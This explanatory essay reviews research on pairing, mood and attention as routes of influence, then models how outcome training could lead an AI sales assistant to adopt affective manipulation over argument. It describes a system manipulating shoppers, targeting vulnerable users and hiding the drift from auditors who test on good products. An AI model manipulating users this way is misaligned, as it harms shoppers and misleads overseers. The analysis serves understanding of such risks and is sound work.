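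Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, identified a further bias against detecting unaware learning. Some people dislike pictures that researchers classify as pleasant, as someone with a phobia of dogs might dislike a cute puppy. If she remembers the puppy, reports that the picture was unpleasant and dislikes the item shown with it, the test wrongly classifies her as unaware and counts her dislike as a reversed effect. In a simulation where pairing was equally strong with and without awareness, and people were aware of most pairings, such mismatches in only 5% to 10% of cases were enough to hide the unaware effect completely.

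Ingendahl and colleagues corrected for this by asking participants how they felt about each picture. In their first experiment, the apparent effect for pairings that participants were unaware of went from −0.53 to −0.12, which was not significantly different from zero. None of their four experiments, with 502 people in total, found a positive effect without awareness. In the last one, the estimate stayed at −0.31 after the correction, probably because people were still inferring the picture from their feelings. They therefore accept that people might learn without awareness and that their test could miss it.

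These studies make it very unlikely that pairing has a large effect on people who do not notice it. A small effect, perhaps under a tenth of a standard deviation, is still possible, and no existing method could reliably detect it.

Early researchers dismissed demand effects partly because pairing seemed to work on people who had not noticed it, and such people could hardly know what the experimenter wanted. The psychologist Corneille points out that this evidence has weakened, so whether demand effects explain the results is an open question again.

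### Three accounts of why pairing works

On the associative account, seeing two things together links them in memory, so seeing one later brings back the feeling attached to the other. This doesn't require any belief about how the two are related, so it could in principle happen unnoticed. Fazio, Olson and their colleague Christopher Jones prefer a different mechanism, in which people mistake the pleasure they get from the picture for a reaction to the Pokémon. This should work best when people don't know where the feeling came from, but the replication found larger effects in people who were aware of the pairings. Olson and Fazio reply that a different set-up might make the source of the feeling easier to confuse.

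According to the propositional account, pairing changes liking only after someone has formed a belief about how the two things are related, which generally takes attention and awareness. *Attitudes beyond associations* (De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran, 2020) describes the steps: a person registers that an item occurs with something good, assumes that things which occur together are usually alike, and concludes that the item is good too. The account also explains why liking for a health product depends on whether it prevents or causes the illness shown with it, which a bare link between the two would not explain.

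Dual-process accounts include both kinds of learning. *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (Gawronski and Bodenhausen, 2018) uses the example of aspirin, which people constantly encounter together with headaches. A mental link between the two would make aspirin slightly unpleasant, while knowing that it relieves headaches makes it welcome. Gawronski and Bodenhausen expect the link to influence quick, spontaneous reactions more, and the knowledge to influence considered ones more.

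The evidence on awareness fits the propositional account best, though a dual-process account can also fit it if the associative part is weak. De Houwer and colleagues concede that experiments will probably never refute either broad approach, because supporters can adjust the details to fit almost any result.

### When a pairing is a kind of evidence

If the propositional account is right, the shopper warms to the pushchair through reasoning. She infers from the happy families in the photographs that owners are happy. That inference would be sensible if the photographs showed a random sample of owners, but it is poor because the retailer hired the families. De Houwer and colleagues therefore treat pairings and persuasive messages as two sources of information about whether something is good.

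This makes pairing more like misleading argument, but the retailer has still stated nothing that the shopper, or a fact-checker, could find to be false, because the shopper supplies the claim herself. De Houwer and colleagues suggest that this gives pairing some advantages, because people remember conclusions better and resist them less when they reach them on their own, though persuasive messages have much stronger effects overall. Pairing would work just as well for a worse product, so it is still useful to call it non-argumentative influence, as long as nobody takes the label to mean that the shopper isn't thinking. A system trained on sales could learn to arrange what appears together so that people draw conclusions that favour the product, and that would deserve attention whichever account is correct.

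The accounts do differ on how well a warning should work. If the effect depends on a belief, telling shoppers that the families are paid models should weaken it, because the photographs are then poor evidence about the pushchair. If the effect comes from an associative link, the warning may change what shoppers say about the pushchair but leave some of their good feeling towards it, since Gawronski and Bodenhausen hold that such links form whether or not people accept what the links seem to imply.

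### Noticing the picture and knowing what it did

Nearly all of this research tests whether people noticed or remembered a pairing, which is different from whether they know it changed their choice. A shopper may remember the happy families in a pushchair advert and still sincerely believe that she bought the pushchair for its brakes. She would count as aware in every experiment described here, but she could not report the influence and would see no reason to resist it.

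In *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, Gawronski and Corneille (2024) separate three things a person might not know: that she likes the pushchair, what made her like it, and how liking it affected what she did. They found surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of any of the three, despite many claims that they are, so we shouldn't assume that shoppers are generally unaware of what influences them. But even if pairing works only when people notice it, they may not understand its effect on them, and asking customers only whether they saw the photographs won't show whether they do.

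## How mood and attention change choices

Pairing seems to depend on the shopper connecting the pushchair with the happy family beside it. Mood doesn't need that connection, so if the assistant's jokes make her more willing to spend, they should help sell whatever it mentions next. This requires the jokes to lift her mood and the better mood to change what she buys. Psychologists have strong evidence for the first step but patchy evidence for the second.

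### Putting people in a mood

Researchers induce moods by showing film clips, playing music, asking people to write about a happy or painful memory, or setting them impossible sums and then criticising their answers. Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *The manipulation of affect*, combined 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations, far above the usual threshold for a large effect. People reacted more strongly to unpleasant material than to pleasant. Film clips work especially well. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states*, another meta-analysis, reports effects between 1.22 and 1.77.

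Most of these studies only ask people how they feel, so demand effects may inflate these figures, as they may inflate the ratings in pairing experiments.

Salespeople usually want customers to be cheerful, but cheerfulness may be harder to produce online. *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* cites a meta-analysis of internet studies that found no support for the effectiveness of techniques meant to induce happiness. Film clips have since worked well in a large online experiment, but an assistant that can only type lacks a film's images and sound.

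### From mood to choice

*The Role of Incidental Affective States in Appetitive Risk Behavior* (Ferrer, Taber and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest comparison of the two steps. It covers 91 experiments in which researchers induced a mood unrelated to the behaviour they then measured, such as eating unhealthy food, drinking or smoking. Every experiment had a comparison group in a neutral mood.

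Inducing an unpleasant mood worsened people's mood by 0.91 standard deviations and increased how much they ate, drank or smoked by 0.29 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.45). If both measures follow a bell curve, a random person from the bad-mood group would feel worse than a random person from the neutral group about 74% of the time, but would eat, drink or smoke more only about 58% of the time. Inducing a pleasant mood had smaller effects, changing mood by 0.62 and behaviour by 0.08 (interval −0.22 to 0.39). A good mood may not affect these behaviours at all, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

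Ferrer and colleagues found that experiments that changed mood more did not have proportionally larger effects on behaviour, except perhaps where the change in mood was exceptionally large, and they advise caution about that exception. Their results therefore do not support assuming that a bad mood's effect on behaviour will be about a third the size of the change in mood, or that a mood twice as bad would have twice the effect.

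By their estimate, the true effect of a bad mood on behaviour also varies widely across experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.76. If those effects follow a bell curve, people in a bad mood would eat or drink *less* in roughly a third of set-ups. The variation is partly due to who took part, as the effect was much larger among people whom the researchers classed as at risk, including emotional eaters, dieters and people who drink to cope with stress. An app that makes such users feel worse before showing them a takeaway menu could therefore do far more harm than the average effect suggests.

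Bad moods also changed what people did, but the effects on their stated intentions (0.06) and attitudes (0.11) were too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who checks for mood effects by asking users what they think of a product could easily miss them. In studies of pairing, liking changes readily but choices often stay the same.

### Which choices a mood affects

Decisions about money seem to be an exception. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) describes an experiment in which 7,000 people made decisions about risk with real money at stake. Some first watched film clips that made them calm, happy, frightened, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, while a control group watched nothing. The clips strongly affected the intended emotions but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. With roughly 1,000 people in each condition, the experiment had about an 80%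 chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.13 standard deviations, so the result is good evidence that any effect on this kind of decision is very small.

A smaller experiment partly contradicts this. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions carried over into risky choices only among men, and more strongly when people didn't know the odds. An effect found in only one sex needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, and Masters et al. also cast doubt on some of the links that others have claimed between particular emotions and risk-taking.

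Sadness appears to make people slightly kinder. *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* (Fan and Cheng, 2026) combined 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found a correlation of 0.13, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.26. A charity's chatbot might therefore raise slightly more money by making donors sad before asking them to give.

One explanation for this pattern, described by Ferrer and colleagues, is that people who feel bad put feeling better ahead of longer-term goals. Ice cream offers quick relief, while a financial gamble mostly doesn't. But one of the researchers' own results fits this explanation badly, because bad moods had less effect on the more pleasurable behaviours.

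The effect of mood on shopping lies somewhere between its effects on snacks and on gambles. *When Does Affect Influence Consumer Judgement* (Puccinelli, 2021) covers 90 experiments on how feelings colour people's evaluations. The average effect was midway between small and medium, or about 0.35 by the usual convention, and attitudes and behaviour changed by similar amounts. That average includes feelings about the product itself, so it probably overstates the effect of an unrelated mood. The effect was stronger when the feeling seemed related to the product, which suggests that jokes about life with a baby should sell more pushchairs than jokes about the weather.

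### Sunny days and life satisfaction

The best-known explanation of such effects is that people treat their mood as information. A shopper asks herself how she feels about the pushchair, notices that she feels good, and takes the feeling as a reaction to the pushchair, even though it came from the jokes.

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) did much to make the idea that mood affects judgment well known. In one of its two experiments, 84 people answered questions by telephone on either sunny or rainy days. Those interviewed on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives overall. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew attention to the weather, presumably because people then attributed their low mood to the rain rather than to their lives.

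Uri Simonsohn points out on the research blog Data Colada that the reported gap was large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. In other research, the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse was about 1.5 points on the same scale.

Much larger studies have not found this effect. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey and found essentially no effect. Lucas and Lawless found none in a sample of a million Americans, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. These studies used ordinary surveys, while Schwarz and Clore had picked days when the weather should have mattered most. Simonsohn replies that an effect as large as theirs should still have been detectable in the averages.

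Schwarz has objected, fairly as a point about the theory, that his study was about mistaking the source of a mood and that the larger studies did not measure mood at all. Weather has only a tiny effect on mood, so it probably didn't change people's moods enough to affect their answers, and the surveys are little help in understanding what happens when mood does change. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be right. The other experiment in the 1983 paper, in which 61 students wrote about a happy or sad event and then judged their lives, does not depend on the weather. Puccinelli's larger collection also supports the explanation that people treat feelings as information, in combination with mental shortcuts, over the other explanations. The broader claim that moods can colour judgements therefore has reasonable support, even though the claim about sunny days has failed.

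The 1983 paper also reports that pointing to an outside cause removed the influence of bad moods but not of good ones. If this result holds up, a warning such as "this assistant uses humour to put you in a buying mood" might do little for a cheerful shopper. The experiments were too small to settle the matter, so a developer who plans to rely on such a warning should test it.

### A week on Facebook

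*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. It withheld a similar number of posts at random from control groups. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

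When Facebook withheld positive posts, the share of positive words that people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Withholding negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) and raised the share of positive ones by 0.06 points (*d* = 0.008). Participants wrote about 200 words each during the week on average, so the largest of these changes amounts to one positive word fewer for every five people. (The smallest effect in the paper, a *d* of 0.001 that people often quote, looks like a misprint, since the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.01.)

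With so many participants, chance is unlikely to explain the main results. It is less clear that anyone's mood changed, because people may copy the tone of what they read without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that copying can't fully explain the results, because people also wrote more positive words when Facebook withheld negative posts. But removing some negative posts raises the proportion of positive ones, so copying could explain this too. The experiment also did not measure choices, so it cannot show whether a gloomier feed changes what people buy or how they vote.

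In the same experiment, people wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. This less famous result is more directly relevant to outcome training, because a feed trained to increase how much people write would be rewarded for keeping emotional posts, whether or not they affected anyone's mood.

PNAS later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which raised questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Users had agreed only to Facebook's general data policy.

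### How looking can tip a choice

Attention works on a much shorter timescale. The standard account is the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) developed in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* to explain how eye movements relate to choices. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* describes their experiment, in which 39 hungry people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10. They then chose between pairs of snacks they had rated zero or higher, knowing they would eat one at the end, while a camera tracked their eyes.

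The model treats a choice as a running tally, *x*, which starts at zero. If it reaches +1, the person takes the snack on the left, and if it reaches −1, the one on the right. At each moment the tally changes by

*k*(*r*_left − *θ* × *r*_right) + noise, while the person looks left, and

*k*(*θ* × *r*_left − *r*_right) + noise, while she looks right.

Here *r* is her rating of each snack, *k* sets how fast the tally moves, and *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of whichever snack she is not looking at. When *θ* is 1, where she looks makes no difference. According to a 2026 version of the same paper, the best fit to the original data had *θ* = 0.3, *k* = 0.0002 per millisecond and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. At that *θ*, a snack counts for 30% of its full value while she is looking at the other one.

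Suppose someone rates both snacks 5. While she looks left, the tally moves towards the left snack by an average of 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5), or 0.0007, every millisecond. It moves towards the right snack at the same average rate while she looks right. If she divides her time equally, each snack has a 50% chance of being chosen.

Now suppose she spends 60% of her time looking left. The average movement is 0.6 × 0.0007 − 0.4 × 0.0007 = 0.00014 per millisecond towards the left snack. Provided that her eyes switch often enough for this average to be a good guide, the chance that she takes the left snack is

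1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × 0.00014 ÷ 0.02²)) ≈ 67%.

With these settings the decision takes about 2.4 seconds, so an extra half second of looking at the left snack has made her twice as likely to choose it as the right one, even though she likes both exactly as much as before. The same formula implies that the right snack would need a rating of about 6.2 to be equally likely to be chosen.

Attention can also make a person less likely to choose an option. The model multiplies an item's value, so attention to something a person dislikes counts against it. If both snacks had a rating of −5, she would be less likely to take the one she looked at longer. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* extends this with an experiment in which people sometimes had to pick the item they liked less. Attention strengthened whatever evidence mattered for the task. A shopper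 ruling out pushchairs may therefore reject the one that the screen makes her study most closely.

### Do people choose what they look at, or look at what they choose?

The 67% figure depends on the assumption that looking at an item makes people more likely to choose it. The original experiment recorded where people looked but did not control it, so people may have looked longer at a snack because they already wanted it. The 2026 version of *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* compares the model with a rival in which some of the looking happens after people have privately made up their minds. If so, some of the looking results from the choice, and directing someone's gaze would affect their choice less than the model predicts.

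Experiments that control how long people see each option suggest a smaller effect than the settings above imply. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a 2020 review, reports that people were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an item when they saw it for 900 milliseconds instead of 300. Even if those are percentage points, they would raise an even chance of choosing the item to only 56 to 61%. With the settings above, a person who spent three-quarters of her time looking at one of two equally liked snacks would choose it about 85% of the time.

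These figures are not strictly comparable, because the options in real experiments are rarely equally attractive, and extra looking matters less when one option is clearly better. The gap is still large enough to suggest that much of the link between gaze and choice comes from people looking at what they already prefer. The experimental figure is the better guide to how much a screen can influence people by directing their eyes.

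### Interrupting people at the right moment

Pärnamets and colleagues (2015) tested whether the timing of a decision could influence moral choices. A computer tracked participants' eyes while they considered a moral question with two possible answers on the screen. It had picked one answer at random as the target, and once a participant had looked at the target for long enough, it prompted them to decide. Participants chose the target more often than expected by chance, although the computer had not changed the question, the answers or where anyone looked.

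The timing of the interruption could explain this result more simply than the idea that eye movements influence even moral reasoning. Suppose a person wavers between two answers and looks more at whichever she currently favours. A computer that interrupts only after she has looked at answer A for a long time will tend to catch her while she favours A, so she would choose A more often even if looking had no influence on her.

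Later studies supported the doubts. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) found that the method could bias simple perceptual judgements but not complex moral ones. Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) also obtained more choices of the target by interrupting people, but acknowledged that the selection problem could explain this result. When they controlled what participants saw, attention itself accounted for only a small part of the link between gaze and choice. Researchers have since tried the timing method on gambles, and *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* still calls it controversial whether attention directly influences choice.

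A retailer might not care which explanation is right. If a shopper is wavering between two pushchairs, an app that shows the "buy" button whenever she lingers on the more expensive one could turn a passing preference into a sale through timing alone, without changing her mind. Most apps can't track eye movements, but they can record how long someone stops scrolling.

### Position and prominence

Outside the laboratory, designers direct attention through the order, size and colour of what people see. Ursu (2018) studied searches on the travel site Expedia where hotels appeared in random order, so better hotels were no more likely to be at the top. Hotels higher up the list received more clicks. But once people had clicked on a hotel, its position no longer affected whether they booked it. A high position still leads to some bookings, because people rarely book a hotel they haven't clicked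 on, but it mainly affects which hotels they consider.

An option's prominence can matter more when people are in a hurry. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices* describes experiments in which bright or colourful packaging led people under time pressure to pick the product they liked least. Such effects can also be stronger when people have a lot on their minds. A shopper comparing pushchairs with a crying baby in her arms is probably easier to influence than one reading reviews in the evening.

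In a chat, the assistant controls how many options the shopper sees and in what order. The last of ten pushchairs on a page still gets a few glances, but a shopper in a conversation won't see one that the assistant never mentions. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues can't show how much this control affects choices, because the chatbots also praised some books and criticised others. A cleaner test would have a chatbot describe every book in equal detail and equally favourably, and change only the order.

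### Pairing, mood and attention compared

The three routes differ most in timing. The effect of pairing builds up over repeated encounters and can outlast them. A single film clip can induce a mood, but the mood has to last until the person chooses. Attention acts during the choice, and in the drift-diffusion model the tally returns to zero before the next choice. Attention may still have a lasting effect, since Pleskac (2023) connects the idea that attention raises an option's value with the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see repeatedly.

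The effect sizes in the table measure different things, so a larger number does not mean a stronger route. The figure for pairing measures a change in liking, those for mood measure changes in behaviour, and the one for attention measures a change in how often people choose an item.

| | Pairing | Mood | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effect | *d* = 0.52 on liking; probably a few percentage points at most on choice after one advertisement | *d* = 0.29 on unhealthy behaviour for bad moods; 0.08, not significant, for good ones; no detectable effect on financial risk-taking | 6 to 11% more choices for an item seen for 900 instead of 300 milliseconds |
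| Persistence | Can outlast the pairings; showing the item alone weakens it, by varying amounts | Probably no longer than the mood itself | Mostly limited to the choice in progress |
| Exposures needed | One may do a little; the effect levels off after about 20 | One induction, shortly before the choice | One screen, during the choice |
| Strength of replication | Strong for liking; weak for choice after a single exposure | Strong for changing mood; mixed for changing choices; the weather result failed | Strong for the link between gaze and choice; moderate for a small causal effect; weak for moral choices |

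## Predicting which kind of influence a reward will favour

A system may never learn a route of influence, even if that route has a large effect on people. A text-only assistant, for instance, can't show film clips. Predicting what a particular system will learn requires four estimates for each route, including the size of its effect.

### A procedure with four estimates

Start by listing the ways in which the system could raise the response that earns the reward. For the pushchair assistant, these include accurate facts, false claims, photographs of happy families, jokes, compliments and a screen that hides the price. It is better to list individual tactics than to have one entry for "emotion", because a joke and a photograph can differ on every estimate. Then ask, for each tactic:

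1. How much does it change the response that the developer counts? If the developer counts sales, a change in liking matters only as far as it changes sales.
2. How often does the reference model already use it?
3. Does its effect arrive before the developer counts the response?
4. Can the data reveal the effect?

A tactic will usually not spread if the answer to any of these questions is very low. In Meta's records for AdLlama, for example, the ads being compared had different wording but the same image, so the model could not have learned from them which images sell, however much images matter.

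### How the reward and the penalty set the mix

The first two estimates go into a formula. Outcome training commonly maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines.

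Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference model writes message *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, and *R*(*y*) the average reward for that message. Training maximises

Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)),

where the probabilities π(*y*) must add up to 1. Adding a term λ(Σ π(*y*) − 1) enforces that condition. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) is zero:

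*R*(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *R*(*y*) ÷ β, plus a constant that is the same for every message. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*) ÷ β).

If all messages of one type earn about the same reward, that type's share after training is proportional to its share in the reference model times e^(reward ÷ β).

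Here is an example with invented numbers. Affective messages, which work through pairing or mood, make up 5% of the reference model's output, and arguments make up the other 95%. Affective messages raise purchases by 2 percentage points more than arguments do. A purchase counts as 1 and no purchase as 0, so the difference in reward is 0.02. When β is 0.01, affective messages gain a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to arguments. Their trained share is

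(0.05 × 7.4) ÷ (0.05 × 7.4 + 0.95) ≈ 28%.

Halving β to 0.005 raises the factor to e⁴, or about 55, and the share to 74%.

| β | Factor in favour of affective messages | Their share after training | Gain in purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 6% | 0.02 pp |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 13% | 0.15 pp |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.5 pp |
| 0.005 | 55 | 74% | 1.4 pp |
| 0.001 | 485 million | almost 100% | 1.9 pp |

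*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the β at which a rarer but better-rewarded output overtakes a common one. In this example, that β is 0.02 ÷ log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 0.007. The paper describes 0.001 as a commonly used value, and at that β the model would produce almost no arguments.

A published value of β means little without the scale of the reward. If the retailer gave 100 points for each purchase instead of 1, a β of 1 would produce the same 28%. A low β may also let a system move towards messages that the reward model overrates and that don't sell anything. Reward models are accurate only on text similar to the text they learned from, and Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty helps to keep the trained model within that range.

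If two types of message earn the same reward, the formula leaves their ratio unchanged at any β. Appeals to feeling therefore become more common relative to argument only if they work better, and a model that mostly argues will keep doing so if the two work equally well.

Some developers use no KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to settle on a few outputs to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Without a penalty, outputs with even a tiny reward advantage could eventually displace the others if rewards are accurate and training runs long enough, but real training usually stops well before that.

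### Where a single average misleads

The formula applies separately to each prompt, and the kind of message that sells best can differ between products. Suppose an honest account of a good pushchair sells 2 points better than an affective message, while for a bad pushchair the affective message sells 2 points better. With β at 0.01, affective messages fall from 5% to 0.7% of the assistant's messages about the good pushchair and rise from 5% to 28% for the bad one. An auditor who tests the system mainly on good products would conclude that training had made it more honest. Differences between users can have the same effect, which fits Williams and Carroll's results with a small vulnerable minority.

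Variation within a type also matters, because training favours the best messages of each type. If affective messages and arguments have the same average purchase rate, their standard deviations could still differ, for example 2 percentage points for affective messages and 1 for arguments. When purchase rates within each type follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of e^(*R* ÷ β) includes a factor of e^(σ² ÷ 2β²). With β at 0.01, that factor is e² for affective messages and e^0.5 for arguments, which raises the affective share from 5% to 19%, although a developer who compared only the averages would predict no change.

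A length penalty, such as the one Meta used for AdLlama, lowers the reward for longer text. Explaining how a pushchair's brakes work takes more words than calling the pushchair adorable, so the penalty may slightly favour appeals to feeling, though nobody intended it to.

Choosing among candidate replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, limits how often the chosen reply can be affective, whereas training has no such limit. If each of twelve candidates has a 5% chance of being affective, at least one will be affective 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The share of chosen replies that are affective therefore can't exceed 46%, however highly the reward model scores them.

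### How a habit spreads during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how the mix changes with each update. Let ω be the factor by which an update changes a message's probability, and *s* the message's score for some trait, here 1 for affective messages and 0 for arguments. The change in the trait's average level is the covariance of ω and *s*, which is positive if the messages that become more likely tend to have the trait. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe natural selection.

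With only two types of message, the covariance is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (ω_affective − ω_argument),

where *p* is the share of affective messages. If that share is 5%, and one update multiplies the probability of affective messages by 1.19 and of arguments by 0.99, the share rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20, or just under one percentage point. If the share were 0.1%, the same advantage would add only 0.02 points, and if it were zero, nothing. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which explores how a model's starting habits shape the outcome of training, calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer".

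The model also has to produce a tactic before a reward can reinforce it. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that extremely unlikely outputs are practically unreachable when sampling is limited. A tactic that appears in one message in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 messages.

Evidence from reasoning tasks also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly promotes outputs that were already plausible. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the points in a text where a trained model differed most from the original. With one training method, the trained model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) had a probability below 1% in the original model at only about 5% of those points. With another method, this almost never happened. This is weaker evidence about tactics than about words, since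 a model could gradually build an unfamiliar tactic from familiar words.

A trait can spread even when it isn't rewarded directly. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice sums and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also contained a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time went on to follow almost every wrong hint in the test. Agreeing with the hint had been a useful shortcut during training, and the Price equation closely tracked the spread of this habit.

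The shortcut in that experiment helped to earn the reward. In another experiment, which used a simple simulated system instead of a language model, Soubki and colleagues gave some outputs a trait that had no effect on the reward but tended to accompany good outputs. That trait spread too. Something similar could happen in a shop if the best products also had the warmest descriptions. A reward model trained on comparisons between products might score warm descriptions higher because those products sold better, and the assistant would become warmer even if warmth sold nothing. Comparing versions of the same ad, as Meta did, reduces this risk.

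### Effects too small for a laboratory

Researchers often plan an experiment to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. To test whether a group's average preference differs from zero, they need about

(1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ *g*² ≈ 7.85 ÷ *g*²

people. That gives roughly 550 people for the surveillance task's effect of 0.12 and 8,700 for its effect of 0.03.

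Clicks need much larger samples, because each view gives only a yes or a no, and nearly always a no. Telling a click rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%, about the difference in Meta's trial of AdLlama, takes

7.85 × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 120,000

views of each version. A psychology laboratory can't recruit 240,000 people for one comparison, but Facebook's experiment on emotional posts had nearly three times as many users. Large platforms can therefore learn from effects that laboratories miss, and a published finding of "no detectable effect" doesn't guarantee that a large platform's system will ignore the tactic. The invented advantage of 2 points is far easier to find. If it raised purchases from 5% to 7%, about 2,200 shoppers per version would be enough.

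Training can also work with less certainty than a scientific study requires. With 12,000 views of each version, a tenth of the number above, an experiment would usually fail to find a statistically significant difference, but a system that kept whichever version scored higher would still choose the better one about 81% of the time. These small improvements can add up over thousands of comparisons.

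The views can also come from many different advertisements. If showing happy families helps many products by a similar amount, a reward model can reach 120,000 views of each version by combining 100 from each of 1,200 products. A fact about one pushchair's brakes appears only in the data for that pushchair, so its effect can't be pooled in this way. A corner shop with 2,000 online visitors a month couldn't learn a 0.2-point effect from its own sales, but it could get the tactic by renting an assistant that a large platform had trained.

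### Effects that arrive late

Attention affects a choice while people are making it, so a reward based on the choice will include that effect. A good mood may last until the end of a conversation, and a reward for a sale at that point can reinforce the earlier jokes. If the developer instead scores each reply separately, the reward reinforces a joke only if people click on it or rate it well.

Rewards capture the effect of pairing less reliably, because it builds up over repeated encounters. Suppose an assistant sends a parent one message a week about nappies. Each message that pairs a brand with a happy family raises the chance that the parent buys the brand by 0.1 percentage points on each of the next 20 weekly shopping trips. If the reward for a message counts only the next trip, each pairing adds 0.001 to the reward. With β at 0.01 and a reference share of 5%, pairing messages rise to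 5.5% of the output. If the reward counts all 20 trips, each pairing adds 0.02 and the share rises to 28%.

Soubki and colleagues' equation implies the same thing, although they did not study delay. If the model updates before the pairings take effect, messages with pairings are no more likely to earn a reward than messages without them. The covariance is then close to zero and the habit doesn't spread.

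The length of the period also changes how easily the developer can detect each kind of influence. Suppose that what a parent buys on one trip is independent of what they buy on the others. Counting 20 trips instead of one then multiplies the random variation by √20, or about 4.5, but multiplies the effect of a pairing by 20, so the developer can detect the pairing with about a twentieth as many parents. Hiding a rival brand on one trip affects only that trip, so counting 20 trips adds random variation but no effect, and the developer needs 20 times as many parents to detect it. In practice, people tend to buy the same brand repeatedly, which makes totals over 20 trips noisier and reduces the advantage for pairing.

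Arguments can also take time to work. An assistant might tell a shopper about a pushchair's brakes, and she might compare it with three rivals and buy it ten days later. A reward for same-day sales would give the assistant no credit for telling her about the brakes.

### The case for argument

*Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports that intending to persuade made people's wording more emotional, both in laboratory experiments and in real-world data. In one experiment, people kept using emotional appeals even when these might backfire. Language models learn from text written by people, so one might expect them to have the same habit.

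Today's assistants mostly persuade through argument rather than feeling. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared the persuasion techniques of language models in everyday conversations with those of people. People tended to use emotion, other people's experiences and social pressure, while the models relied mainly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning. Jain (2026), in *The Art of Convincing*, put a language model in the place of the human persuader and also found that it tended to avoid emotional and personal tactics. Because of these habits, argument starts with a large advantage in the formula.

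*Spontaneous Persuasion* found that compliments were the exception, with models and people using them at similar rates. A reward that favours flattery therefore has more existing behaviour to reinforce than one that favours, say, frightening people.

These studies can't supply the reference share for a particular shop, because an instruction to act as an enthusiastic salesperson might change which tactics the model uses. The developer can measure the share by collecting 1,000 replies to realistic prompts, with the shop's instructions in place, and labelling the tactics in each. If 5% of the replies are affective, the true share is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

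If 1,000 replies contain no examples of a tactic, its true share could still be as high as 0.3%. With β at 0.005 and the same advantage of 2 points, a tactic with that reference share would grow to 14% of the output.

Argument also has stronger effects overall than pairings, in the judgement of De Houwer and colleagues, who put the difference as large for persuasive messages. Language models' knowledge adds to this advantage, because a model can immediately produce relevant facts about almost any product or policy. Knowledge helps less when the facts favour a rival product. If a model is rewarded for selling a bad pushchair, its knowledge helps mainly by making false or selective claims more convincing.

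*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied debates between people and a language model. Appeals to logic were among the model's most common strategies, and people changed their stance after 50% of them, compared with 83% of replies that encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources. Pointing to sources is still closer to argument than to feeling. Yet people rated replies that used their own stories as the most persuasive. A reward for changing opinions might therefore teach the model to point to sources, while a reward for seeming persuasive might teach it to talk about the user's life. The model didn't use its strategies equally often or in the same situations, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what changed people's minds.

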